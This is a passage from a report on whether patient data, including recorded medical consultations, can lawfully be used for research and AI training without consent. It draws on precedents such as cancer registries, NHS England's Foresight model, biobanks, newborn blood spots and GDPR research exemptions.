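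Removing the names would have solved the legal problem, but not for a registry that needed to know who the patients were. In December 1999, the Court of Appeal had ruled in favour of Source Informatics, a company that wanted to buy prescription records from pharmacists and sell the information to drug firms. The court held that the pharmacists would not breach confidence if they removed the patients' identities first. The ruling is probably the best English precedent for the argument's first premise, and it concerned a commercial use.

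Parliament responded with section 60 of the Health and Social Care Act 2001, which is now section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024) explains that section 251 lets the Health Secretary make regulations that bypass the duty of confidentiality for defined medical purposes. Data protection law still applies.

The first regulations, in 2002, gave cancer registries standing permission to receive identifiable information. The listed purposes were monitoring the disease, auditing and planning care, research approved by an ethics committee, and advising worried relatives about their own risk. Since 2021, the main legal basis for cancer registration in England has been formal directions from the Health Secretary to the NHS body that runs it. Patients can ask the registry to remove their details.

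### Applying for section 251 support

Other researchers have to apply. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a panel that includes lay members, examines each application and advises the Health Research Authority, which makes the decision on research. The researchers also need ethics committee approval.

The panel first considers whether the project has a medical purpose and serves the public interest. The law rules out support if the applicants could reasonably achieve the same result another way, given the cost and the available technology, so they have to explain why they can't ask for consent or use anonymous data. They also have to justify each identifier they request and say when they will delete it. The panel expects them to have discussed the project with patients and to publicise it so that people can object. Support usually comes with conditions and an annual review.

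Much of this resembles the test for a waiver of consent. But Section 251 can release a doctor from the duty of confidentiality because Parliament passed it, while an English ethics committee can't do that by approving a study.

Support under section 251 doesn't oblige anyone to release the data. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a group that advises the health service on releasing data, describes a further review that one study had to go through. The Institute of Occupational Medicine wanted to trace the deaths of former professional footballers in England and Wales, using a database of players compiled by Barry Hugman. The group thought the study was potentially valuable, with implications for other contact sports, but did not support the application as it stood.

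The advisers worried that the researchers might match records to the wrong people, since a footballer from the 1960s may share his name with many other men. They pointed out that section 251 support would not cover anyone matched by mistake. They suggested that NHS England do the matching itself and at first send back only statistics on how well it had worked. They also wanted the players to receive a leaflet, with a chance to opt out, before any data was transferred. They noted that the details in Hugman's database were still personal data, even if they came from a public source, so the institute needed a legal basis for using them. A British team that collected medical videos from YouTube would face the same requirement.

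An English hospital with an archive of taped consultations could try this route. It would have to show that training a system to recognise slurred speech was medical research in the public interest and that it couldn't reasonably ask the patients for consent, but it wouldn't have to claim that nobody could recognise their voices.

### The Nordic registers

Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden give every resident a personal number, which appears in hospital records, prescriptions, school records and the register of deaths. Sweden introduced its numbers in 1947 and Denmark in 1968. Researchers there can link these records without guessing whether two records with the same name belong to the same person.

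A 2019 Danish study led by Anders Hviid linked vaccination records to psychiatric diagnoses for 657,461 children without asking their parents for consent. Of these children, 6,517 had a diagnosis of autism. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not (the hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02). Parents who distrust vaccines may well distrust researchers too, so a study of volunteers could have missed many of the unvaccinated children it needed for comparison.

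National law authorizes this kind of research. Norwegian law has required doctors to report cancers since the early 1950s. For research with existing registers, Danish law allows the use of sensitive data without consent in studies of significant importance to society, and bars later use of that data for anything but research or statistics. A Danish study that uses only register data generally doesn't need an ethics committee's approval. Swedish law does require ethical approval, and the agency that holds the register then makes its own decision about confidentiality. A 2019 Finnish law set up a single authority, Findata, to grant permits. The European Health Data Space extends this model in some respects to the whole EU.

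The researchers rarely see a personal number. Statistics Denmark, for example, links the registers, replaces the numbers with codes and lets approved researchers work on the coded data through a remote connection. They can export tables and other aggregate results, but not individual records.

### What made the research lawful

Danish law permits the use of personal numbers to link records for a study without patients' consent. The numbers are removed after the records are linked, and the researcher analyses coded records. The coding reduces the risk to the people in the data, but it is not what made consent unnecessary, because the identifiable records had already been used.

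American cancer registries work on the same principle. State laws require hospitals to report cases with patients' names, and HIPAA allows this because the registries are public health authorities. For these reports, the hospitals don't rely on the HIPAA rules that Le-Duc and colleagues cite, which cover de-identified data.

A defender of the fourth premise could fairly reply that many epidemiologists handle only coded records, and that the Source Informatics ruling let a company do so for profit. Such work is a precedent for training on edited transcripts. It is a weaker precedent for audio, because removing the voice from a recording leaves little of use, unlike removing the patient's name from a prescription record.

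Registries may be the better precedent for developers who need real voices. They show that a society can decide to use identifiable information without consent when the purpose is important enough, so the argument could do without its doubtful first premise. But the developers would then need what the registries had, either a law or a decision by someone with legal authority to weigh the project against patients' confidentiality. Neither a clinic's permission to keep recordings for Anna Reiter's care nor a paragraph on ethics in the paper that releases a dataset meets that requirement.

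### care.data and the National Data Opt-Out

Legal authority doesn't guarantee that the public will accept a project. In spring 2013, the agency that held England's health data announced care.data, a programme to combine information from GP practices, hospitals and social care. According to *Going Digital* (2016), researchers, NHS planners and commercial organisations would be able to use the data. The programme included everyone who didn't opt out, but the agency did not make clear how to opt out. It replaced names with a unique identifier, but critics thought this would do little to prevent re-identification. People also worried that consultancies, drug companies and the police would get access.

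NHS England paused the programme in 2014 and closed it in 2016. Meanwhile, the agency admitted that it had failed to act on about 700,000 people's requests not to share their data.

Since 2018, patients have been able to use the National Data Opt-Out, a single setting that stops the use of their confidential information for research and planning. More than three million people, roughly one in twenty, had used it by early 2022. Over a million of them opted out in one month in 2021, when the NHS was planning another large collection of GP records. That plan collapsed within weeks of its launch, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) by the campaign group medConfidential.

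The opt-out normally applies to research under section 251, but not to anonymised data or to studies for which the patient has given consent. If Anna Reiter lived in England and opted out, the NHS would normally have to leave her out of a study whose researchers had persuaded the Confidentiality Advisory Group that they needed her name. But it could include her in a dataset that it had classed as anonymous, even if nobody outside the project had reviewed that decision. Institutions therefore have a reason to class data as anonymous in doubtful cases, because patients then have no say in its use.

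### Foresight

The largest test so far of whether this tradition extends to AI is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to an auto-complete function for medical timelines. The researchers turn each patient's history into a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions, and the model learns to predict the next event from the earlier ones. Such a model can generate a possible future for a patient by adding each predicted event to the sequence and predicting again.

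NHS England says the training data contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from between November 2018 and December 2023. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides about the project, puts the total at about 8 billion, from eight datasets. The data did not include speech, though the team hopes to add clinicians' notes. Everything stayed in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computing system where approved researchers can analyse records but can't take them away. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

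#### The COVID-19 data

The GP records were from a collection the government ordered in 2020, during the pandemic. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* states that the order covers only collecting and using data for COVID-19 purposes. The researchers' slides mention the same limit. But when King's College London announced the project, it described a model that could help the NHS move towards prevention by predicting heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses. Some of these predictions are relevant to COVID-19, which can damage the heart. It is harder to see why a model limited to COVID-19 would need to predict 40,000 kinds of event, unless the researchers counted studying any effect of the pandemic on anyone's health as a COVID-19 purpose.

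Doctors found out from the publicity in May 2025 that GP data was being used to train an AI model. The British Medical Association (the doctors' trade union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. GPs had legal as well as professional reasons to care. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each GP practice is legally responsible for its patients' records, and that the partners who run it decide what to share.

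The two bodies' joint committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. In early June, NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. The doctors complained, as RCGP (2025) put it, that information intended for COVID-19 research had been used to train an AI program. They did not allege that anyone had leaked data or identified a patient.

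#### Whether the records were anonymous

In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, NHS England said that the training data were anonymised, so that the project used no personal data and the GDPR did not apply. For the same reason, most patients could not opt out. NHS England excluded the records of patients who had told their GP practice not to share them, but did not apply other opt-outs.

medConfidential disputes this in its complaint to the Information Commissioner. It argues that NHS England replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but left every other field untouched. A woman who has had three children is almost certainly identifiable from the dates of the births, and the pseudonym then connects those dates to everything else in her record.

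Even the dates of two births may be enough to identify a woman. About 1,600 women give birth in England on an average day. Suppose that 500 of them have another baby within three years. Those births could fall on any of about 800 days, so the two dates together would often fit only one woman, and her friends and relatives know both. The Secure Data Environment makes it much harder for anyone to look for her, but this protection does not make the records anonymous. The regulator's guidance, which medConfidential quotes, treats pseudonymised data as personal data.

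#### Who approved the project

NHS England tells the public that independent advisers review requests for data, and that a group including representatives of the two doctors' bodies reviews requests for GP data. medConfidential searched the minutes of both groups and found no sign that either had considered Foresight. Foresight was part of a wider COVID-19 research programme coordinated by the charity Health Data Research UK. A board within the programme approved individual projects.

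NHS England's case study says that members of the public took part in "rigorous approval processes". That may be true of the programme's board, but the board was not independent of the programme. NHS England (2025) lists the charity as the applicant for the whole programme and 16 universities as the data controllers, the organisations legally responsible for deciding how to use the data. With so many bodies involved, each could assume that another had checked whether the original permission covered an AI model.

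After the pause, NHS England sent the programme's other pending projects to its independent advisers. The advisers at first declined to support most of them, according to medConfidential. The programme's own board therefore seems to have applied a lower standard.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked into the matter, but its report does not seem to be public. medConfidential, a fierce critic of the charity, reports in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the ICO accepted Foresight as a COVID-19 project and held NHS England, rather than the charity, responsible for the data. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's disclosure log, records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

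#### The position in 2026

The project is still on hold. In August 2026, the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length. They had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training data, and had begun to measure how well it predicted outcomes. But they lost access before they had asked to take any results out of the secure environment, so nobody outside the project can check how well Foresight works. The case study still says that it "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

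The government has meanwhile widened the permitted uses of the pandemic GP data. Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, told NHS England's board about directions the Health Secretary issued in February. They allow approved studies to use the records of people who have consented to take part, or of people who can't decide for themselves if someone who advises on their wishes thinks they would have agreed. medConfidential complains that this breaks the promise to use the data only for COVID-19. It does, although patients who can decide for themselves are asked first. The directions would not help Foresight, since none of its 57 million patients consented.

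### How a registry differs from a trained model

Foresight resembled a registry more than most AI projects do, because a public body held the data and the model. The table compares Foresight and a registry with a speech recogniser that a company trains on a clinic's recordings.

| | Cancer registry | Foresight | Company's speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How many people get each cancer and how long they live, plus research that others approve | What will happen next to a patient, across 40,000 kinds of event | Which words someone said, in any product the company chooses |
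| Output | Counts and rates | A model that can generate medical histories | A model that the company can copy and sell |
| Custodian | A public body | A public body, with unclear lines of approval | The company |
| Removing one person | Delete the record, though published figures remain | Retrain the model | Find the recordings, retrain the model and replace every copy |

The uses of registry data are less fixed than defenders of confidentiality might like. The 2002 regulations allowed research in general, and scientists have since used the registries to study questions that nobody had in mind when the patients fell ill. But each new study needs its own approval, whereas people can use a trained model to answer new questions without going back to a committee.

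They can also ask questions that the training data can't answer. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes an audit of 945,707 hours of hospital patients' data, which found that some parts of a treatment never occurred separately. A model trained on such records will still predict what one part would do alone, but it has little basis for that prediction.

A registry's output is also easier to check for private information. A statistician can see in a table that only one person in a village had a rare cancer and remove that number, but nobody can inspect a large model in the same way. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) therefore proposes that researchers test their models inside the secure environment and release only their findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug.

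That rule is good for much medical research, but it doesn't work for speech recognition. A recogniser stores what it has learned about slurred speech across millions of numbers, so a doctor can't apply it by reading a summary. If the model can't leave the secure environment, the hospital has to run it there, which may be possible for one health service but would not give a company a product to sell elsewhere.

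The dispute over Foresight arose even though the records had a public custodian, but the custodian made it easier to resolve. The doctors knew whom to ask, and NHS England could stop the work by withdrawing access. A GP with the same objection to a company's model would first have to find out that the company had trained on the records, and then perhaps go to court.

The team behind a model like Foresight could remove a person after training by deleting their record and training the model again, although ZME Science reports that removal is impossible at that point. Retraining after every objection would be very expensive, but the team could remove many people at once whenever it trained a new version. Registries have a milder form of the same problem. If Karl Reiter asks a registry to delete his record, it will not recalculate last year's survival rates. But those rates reveal practically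 nothing about him, whereas a model might retain something of his history.

These differences matter much less when researchers use patients' records to test a model than when they use them to train one. Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases, was trained on the records of British volunteers. Its developers then tested it on Danish registers, which produced statistics on how accurate its predictions were. A hospital could similarly run a finished speech recogniser over its archive on its own computers, count the errors for each dialect and illness, publish the error rates and delete the transcripts. The patients' voices would never become part of the product, and the hospital could leave out anyone who objected. Epidemiology is a good precedent for this kind of testing if the hospital gets the kind of approval that epidemiologists need.

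## Biobanks and stored samples as precedents

Le-Duc and colleagues also cite biobanks, which they say often use de-identified data without individual consent. This is true of many collections of human samples, but not of the best known.

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds samples, scans and health records from 500,000 volunteers. Between 2006 and 2010, they came to assessment centres, answered questions about their lives and gave blood. According to UK Biobank's (2026) report on a recent leak, they agreed to let the charity follow their health records and share their data with researchers anywhere, in universities or companies, for health-related research in the public interest. They can withdraw without giving a reason, and about 2,000 have withdrawn completely.

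UK Biobank's volunteers gave broad consent, meaning they knew they were giving blood for research, though nobody in 2006 could have told them which studies would use it. UK Biobank is therefore a precedent for asking for consent. Asking can also have drawbacks. UK Biobank invited about nine million people to recruit half a million, and those who joined were healthier and better off than average.

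Other collections are by-products of care. When Karl Reiter's doctors suspect bowel cancer, they send a piece of tissue to a laboratory, which examines it and stores what is left in a block of wax. Years later, a researcher wants to use the block. Karl gave the tissue because he was ill, just as Anna Reiter spoke to Dr Brandt because she was ill. Only collections like this are a precedent for using recorded consultations without consent.

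### The Havasupai samples

Someone can sign a consent form without agreeing to what researchers later do. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. The donors understood that the researchers wanted to find the cause of the diabetes, but the form they signed was much broader and mentioned the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". English was a second language for many of the donors.

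Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the offence, because the findings were about the whole tribe.

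The tribe and some of its members sued. In 2010, the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the form covered the later studies. The university could plausibly have argued that it covered schizophrenia as a behavioural disorder, but that argument would not extend to the research on ancient migration.

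The same could happen with speech. Suppose Anna Reiter signs a form that lets a company use her recording "to improve healthcare software", and Dr Brandt tells her this means better transcription. If the company then trains a program to detect dementia, the form may cover it, but she could reasonably say she had not agreed to that.

### Leftover tissue

In 1999, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that American institutions stored more than 307 million tissue samples, most of them taken for diagnosis or treatment. If American researchers cannot readily find out whose sample they have, they can usually study it without asking the patient, as they can with stored recordings. English law has a similar rule for tissue from living patients, but requires an ethics committee to approve the study.

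Le-Duc and colleagues are right about this practice. It is long established and lawful, and it has helped researchers learn a great deal about cancer.

Patients who object have had little success claiming that they own the tissue. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia and used part of it to develop a line of cells for research. In 1990, the California Supreme Court refused to treat this as a taking of his property. *Newborn Screening Programs* (2026), a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, recounts that the court considered informed consent a better way to protect patients' privacy and dignity. The court did let Moore sue over his doctor's failure to tell him about the research and the money it might make, so the case supports disclosure to patients.

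In September 2015, 16 US federal agencies proposed extending the Common Rule to research on all human samples, which would have required consent even when no one could identify the donor. Patients could have given broad consent once, on a short form, and ethics committees could rarely have waived the requirement. The agencies argued that people want to be asked, and that genetics was making it harder to call any sample anonymous. The rule would have covered only samples collected after it took effect, so older samples would have stayed available.

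Most commenters opposed this proposal. Universities and hospitals expected the forms to be expensive and feared that researchers would lose samples from patients who were never asked. Some pointed out that a hospital would have to keep a record linking each sample to the patient's answer, which could make privacy worse. The agencies dropped the proposal in January 2017, but they did add a requirement to tell study participants whether researchers may profit from their samples and whether others may reuse the de-identified samples without asking again.

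This is probably the best evidence for the fourth premise, because the agencies publicly considered a consent requirement and decided against it. But the proposal covered samples, not information, so it would not have applied to recordings. The objection about record-keeping is also weaker for speech, since an ambient scribe already links each recording to a patient.

### Newborn blood spots

American states test newborns for serious inherited diseases using a few drops of blood dried on a card. The first programmes began in the 1960s and did not ask for parents' consent. Some blood is usually left over, and many states have kept the cards and let researchers use them. Parents who discovered this have sued several states.

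In Texas, five parents sued in 2009 because the state had stored their children's blood without consent. The state settled and agreed to destroy more than five million blood cards. By then, the legislature had passed a law allowing parents to have a card destroyed. Soon after the settlement, the *Texas Tribune* reported that the state had given about 800 samples, without names, to a US military laboratory that was building a DNA database for forensic work. Parents who would have accepted research on childhood disease might well have refused this use.

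In Minnesota, the parents won under the state's genetic privacy law. The state supreme court ruled in *Bearder v. State* (2011) that the blood samples were genetic information, so the health department needed written consent to keep or use them for anything beyond screening, unless another law expressly allowed it. The state later destroyed about a million blood sample cards. In 2014, the legislature changed the law to let the department keep new cards unless parents object.

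Together, these two states destroyed more than six million cards, many of which researchers could have used to study diseases that begin before birth. Most parents might have agreed to that research if the states had asked.

Courts have dealt with the question at greatest length in Michigan. According to *Kanuszewski, et al. v. Mich. Dep’t of Health & Hum. Servs* (2025), the state intends to keep its blood spots for 100 years. It uses them to check its own tests and sometimes to identify crime victims, and it gives researchers access to anonymised spots. Four families with nine children sued in 2018. In *Kanuszewski et al* (2023), a federal trial judge ruled in their favour. The judge noted that the programme had approved every request for blood spots in 11 years and had no known record of how many samples had gone to outside researchers.

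A federal appeals court reversed the decision in June 2025. The families had relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. According to Notice & Comment, the judges reasoned that storing a card is not a search because the state is not trying to find anything out, and that giving a card to a private researcher is not a search because the government learns nothing from it. They also reasoned that keeping a card is not a seizure, because the families had not identified any state law that gave them a right to possess it.

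The families had also claimed a constitutional right to direct their children's medical care. According to Courthouse News, Judge Richard Griffin replied that storage is not medical care and that no court has recognised a fundamental right to refuse the use of a child's anonymised blood for other purposes. On 23 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

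The Michigan ruling gives little support to use without consent. The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, and most speech developers are private. The ruling also leaves states free to require consent by statute, as Minnesota had done. Recordings have legal protection that blood spots lack, because a patient in California can sue over the recording itself, whoever owns the file.

The post on Notice & Comment argues that the judges should have asked whether parents had a reasonable expectation of privacy, instead of whether they owned the blood. The privacy question would suit speech better, because a clinic that records a patient on its own equipment has a good claim to own the file, but the patient's objection is about who hears it.

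### Iceland's Health Sector Database

Iceland tried to build a national database of information from medical records on presumed consent, which meant patients were included unless they opted out. A 1998 law allowed a licensed company to compile it, and the licence went to Íslensk erfðagreining, the Icelandic arm of the genetics company deCODE. The law also allowed links to databases of family trees and genetic data, according to *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, a summary from Persónuvernd, the Icelandic data protection authority. About 20,000 people opted out.

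In February 2000, the guardian of a teenager named Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the health authorities to keep her father's records out of Iceland's Health Sector Database. He had died in 1991, seven years before the law authorizing the database existed, so he never had a chance to object. The authorities refused, and Ragnhildur went to court.

In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court held that Ragnhildur could not opt out of the database on her father's behalf, because his personal rights had ended with his death. But she had an interest of her own, because someone could use his records to infer characteristics that she might have inherited.

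The court then found that the database would not adequately protect people's identities. The plan was to leave out names and exact addresses and to replace each patient's identity number with a code by one-way encryption, which is practically impossible to reverse. The judges accepted that the encryption would work, but the records would still include age, municipality, marital status, education and profession. They thought these details, combined with a particular disease, could be enough to identify someone.

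By that reasoning, a record of a married baker of 61 from Lindach with a tremor needs no name.

The government replied that the database would release only statistics. The court answered that the law contained no such limit, and that nobody had yet written rules on what users could ask or what answers they would get. The law had created several bodies to supervise the database, but the court held that supervision could not replace definite rules in the law. It upheld Ragnhildur's right to keep her father's records out of the database.

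The judges wrote that giving a private company access to records without consent would not necessarily violate the constitution, but that the legislature would have to do its utmost to stop anyone from tracing the data to individuals. They ruled on one woman's claim and did not strike down the law. deCODE never built the database and continued its research with volunteers.

The most ambitious attempt to build such a collection on presumed consent is a poor precedent for Le-Duc and colleagues. It had a statute, a right to opt out and several supervisors, none of which MultiMed-ST had, and the court still found that its promise of anonymity lacked support.

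### Finland's rule for old samples

Finland has been more successful. Under its Biobank Act, in force since September 2013, a biobank needs the patient's consent for new samples. Hospitals can transfer samples they already had when the Act took effect, including those taken for diagnosis, if an ethics committee approves and the people concerned get notice and a chance to refuse.

Suppose Karl Reiter had his biopsy in Finland in 2009. If the hospital can find his address with reasonable effort, it must write to him before it transfers the block. If it can't, it can publish a general notice in the official gazette, in newspapers and online. Karl can refuse, and if he misses the notice, he can forbid further use later. He can also ask whether a biobank holds his tissue and where it has sent samples.

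The general notice is the weak point, because few people read the official gazette, and someone who never sees the notice has no real opportunity to refuse. But the hospital can rely on the notice only for patients it has tried to find, so it must still write to the others.

The cut-off date also stops a hospital from collecting new samples without consent and later calling them old material. A similar law for recordings could let clinics use tapes from the 1990s without explicit consent, as Le-Duc and colleagues want, provided that patients were notified and could refuse, and that someone other than the researchers approved the use. The law could still require consent for new recordings. This would address most of the practical difficulties that Le-Duc and colleagues describe.

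### How a voice resembles a genome

These precedents mostly concern tissue or the records attached to it, so they support the argument only if a recording is similar enough to a sample. The two are alike in some ways. Anna Reiter can replace a stolen password, but she cannot replace her genome and can do little to change her voice. Both can also reveal health information she did not mean to share, such as a disease risk in her genome or signs in her voice that she may already have the disease.

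DNA and voice recordings also both identify a person through comparison with another sample. UK Biobank calls the risk from genetic data "relatively small" in practice, because someone would need a second sequence from the same person with a name attached. Identifying a voice likewise requires a named recording of the speaker.

Voice recordings linked to a person's name are much more common than genomes linked to one. Most people have never had their DNA sequenced, but many have left voicemail messages, phoned a bank that records its calls, or appeared in a friend's video. UK Biobank's reason for calling genetic data fairly safe therefore does not apply to voice recordings, which are more of a concern.

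On the other hand, an attacker with a person's DNA can search for that person's relatives. In 2018, the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a database of about 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative of about 60% of Americans of European descent. Police in California had just used this method to find a serial murderer. An attacker has no comparable way to find Anna Reiter from recordings of her cousins' voices.

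### Where the likeness fails

Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir's argument carries over only partly to recorded speech, because a father's voice reveals much less about his daughter than his genome does. In 2013, Iceland's data protection authority stopped deCODE from using relatives' DNA and the country's family trees to estimate the genotypes of about 280,000 people who had never taken part in its research. Nobody could reconstruct a patient's voice from relatives' data in this way. But if a man tells his doctor about an inherited disease, his words may reveal his daughter's risk as clearly as a blood test would.

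DNA also identifies people more precisely than voice does. A few dozen well-chosen points in a genome can distinguish one person from everyone except an identical twin, while a speaker recogniser produces more false matches as the number of candidates grows. A genome stays almost the same for life, but a voice changes with age and illness. A clinic can also disguise a recorded voice, though this makes the recording somewhat less useful.

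In other respects, recordings are more sensitive than samples. Anyone can listen to a recording, while learning anything from Karl's tissue block takes a laboratory. Someone with a clear recording of Anna Reiter could also use software to imitate her voice on a call to her bank, which they could not do with her genome.

The block also contains nothing Karl chose to say, so studying it is less likely to betray a confidence than reusing what a patient told her doctor.

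Finally, a physical sample can be easier to take back than a recording. Arizona State University returned the Havasupai blood and Texas destroyed its cards, which prevented further research on those samples but did not undo earlier research. A developer can delete its copy of a recording, but it cannot be sure that nobody else has one.

### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank shares its data under controlled access. Researchers apply, UK Biobank checks them and their projects, and their institutions sign a contract not to pass the data on. On 14 April 2026, someone who asked to remain anonymous warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba.

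UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the project. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants, including one that described data on all 500,000.

In two of the three cases, according to the lead researchers, someone outside the approved team had used a colleague's account. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. Nobody had broken into the system from outside. The online platform holding the data blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the files and exported them as if they were results, and no system checked the contents of the exported files.

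Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The Oversight Committee admits that its account relies heavily on what the institutions told it and that it had little opportunity to check.

The older copies may be a bigger problem. From 2012 to 2024, approved researchers could download data to their own computers but had to delete it when their project ended. About 700 institutions with expired contracts have not confirmed that they deleted the data. Some researchers have also published data by accident, usually when they posted their analysis code on the website GitHub. The Next Web, citing an investigation by the *Guardian*, reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

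The contracts were similar to the one that reassured the Australian regulator in the I-MED case. But I-MED had a single recipient, which reported its own mistakes, while UK Biobank had thousands of projects around the world and learned of the listings only through a tip-off. A month before the discovery, medConfidential, a persistent critic, had complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that "Safeguards promised in theory are undermined in practice", and events supported it on this point.

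De-identification probably limited the harm. UK Biobank gives researchers no names, exact dates of birth or unedited notes, and by default it blurs the faces in brain scans. It knows of no participant who has been identified without their own help. The chair of its Oversight Committee told participants that the data contained no indirectly identifying information, but the committee acknowledges in its own report that someone could identify a participant by combining the data with public sources. The committee also calls the data "pseudonymised" in the report, which is a better description.

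A leak of recorded consultations would be worse, because a buyer could recognise the voice of someone he knew without matching the data against a second database. A recorded consultation would also be small enough to email, whereas UK Biobank never let researchers download its whole-genome sequences, at first because the files were too large.

UK Biobank closed the platform in April and promised not to reopen it until a person or a program checks every file that leaves. Checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is also buying an automated system, due in 2027. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reported that UK Biobank planned to let researchers back in stages from September, but Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that it was still waiting for official approval in mid-November.

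Inoue and Viberg Johansson, in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (2026), point out that vetting researchers before giving them access could not have prevented the listings, because the data had gone to approved projects. They want supervision to continue for as long as anyone uses the data. They also warn that slow, complicated rules can lead researchers to take insecure shortcuts, such as keeping local copies.

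Output checks work better for tables than for trained models. The Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data. A hospital that let developers train on its recordings therefore could not keep those recordings private just by blocking downloads.

Consent did not prevent the leak, but it affected what UK Biobank could do afterwards. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants to explain the leak and remind them that they could leave. By 22 May, 158 of them, about one in 2,700, had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The people who were most upset had first heard about the leak from the news. After a similar leak, a clinic that had shared recordings without asking its patients would have to tell them about the sharing and the leak at the same time.

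## Research exemptions in European and Asian law

A research exemption is a statutory rule that frees researchers from a duty that others who use personal data must meet. Unlike a waiver, which an ethics committee grants for a single study, an exemption covers everyone who meets its conditions, and researchers often judge for themselves whether they do. It frees them only from the duty it names. For example, a country might let researchers keep a recording that a patient wants deleted but still require her consent before they use it.

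The VietMed and MultiMed papers both cite research exemptions to argue that consent was unnecessary, but most of the provisions they cite concern duties other than obtaining consent.

### Two permissions under the GDPR

Suppose Anna Reiter's clinic is in Germany, and a speech company wants to train on her recording without asking her. As long as she is identifiable, the company must satisfy two articles of the GDPR. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and Article 9 bans the use of health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies.

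The lawful basis is the easier of the two requirements to meet. A company can rely on its "legitimate interests" if the patient's interests do not outweigh them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) accept that research, even commercial research, can be such an interest and often carries significant weight. The GDPR also presumes that research is compatible with the clinic's original purpose for collecting the data, so nobody has to show that training a model is closely enough related to treating a patient.

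None of this lifts Article 9's ban on using health data. The exception for scientific research, Article 9(2)(j), lets researchers use such data without consent only if the research is based on EU or national law. That law must be proportionate and include specific measures to protect people. Article 89 adds safeguards, above all that researchers use no more personal data than they need. If no such law covers a project, the EDPB suggests asking for explicit consent.

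Germany has several such laws. Under its Federal Data Protection Act, a company may use health data for research without consent if this is necessary and the company's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. It must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows. It may not publish personal data without consent, except where this is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. A company that passed the balancing test could therefore train a model on its own computers, but it could not post the recordings online unless they were anonymous.

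Another German law, the Health Data Use Act of 2024, lets a clinic reuse its own patients' data for medical research without consent if it pseudonymises the data. The Act generally forbids the clinic to pass the data to anyone else without consent or some other legal permission. Dr Brandt's clinic could rely on the Act to study tremors in its own recordings, but not to send the recordings to the speech company.

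In Ireland, researchers need explicit consent for health research unless a national committee decides that the public interest significantly outweighs the need for consent. A German company can make a similar judgement itself, though a regulator may later disagree.

### What counts as research

The GDPR does not define scientific research. The EDPB proposes six factors for identifying it: a systematic method, adherence to ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. If a project meets all six, the EDPB presumes that it is scientific research. Otherwise, the organisation has to justify calling it that.

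Two of the EDPB's examples help show when a speech company's work counts as research. In the first, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits the project to an ethics board and publishes the results in a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research, even if the start-up later makes money from it. In the second, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing, which the EDPB does not count as research.

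A scribe company that retrains its model every month on the latest consultations and publishes nothing looks more like the retailer. If the same company worked with a hospital to measure how often its software mistranscribes people with Parkinson's disease, and published the error rates, it would look more like the start-up. Companies do both kinds of work, sometimes with the same recordings, so one study does not necessarily make a company's whole archive research data.

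Researchers who qualify still have duties to patients. Under the GDPR, a clinic that recorded Anna Reiter must tell her before reusing the recording for research, however much work that takes. A company that gets the recording from the clinic does not have to tell her if doing so would take disproportionate effort. She can also ask for the recording to be deleted. Researchers can refuse only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which is hard to argue when she is one speaker among thousands.

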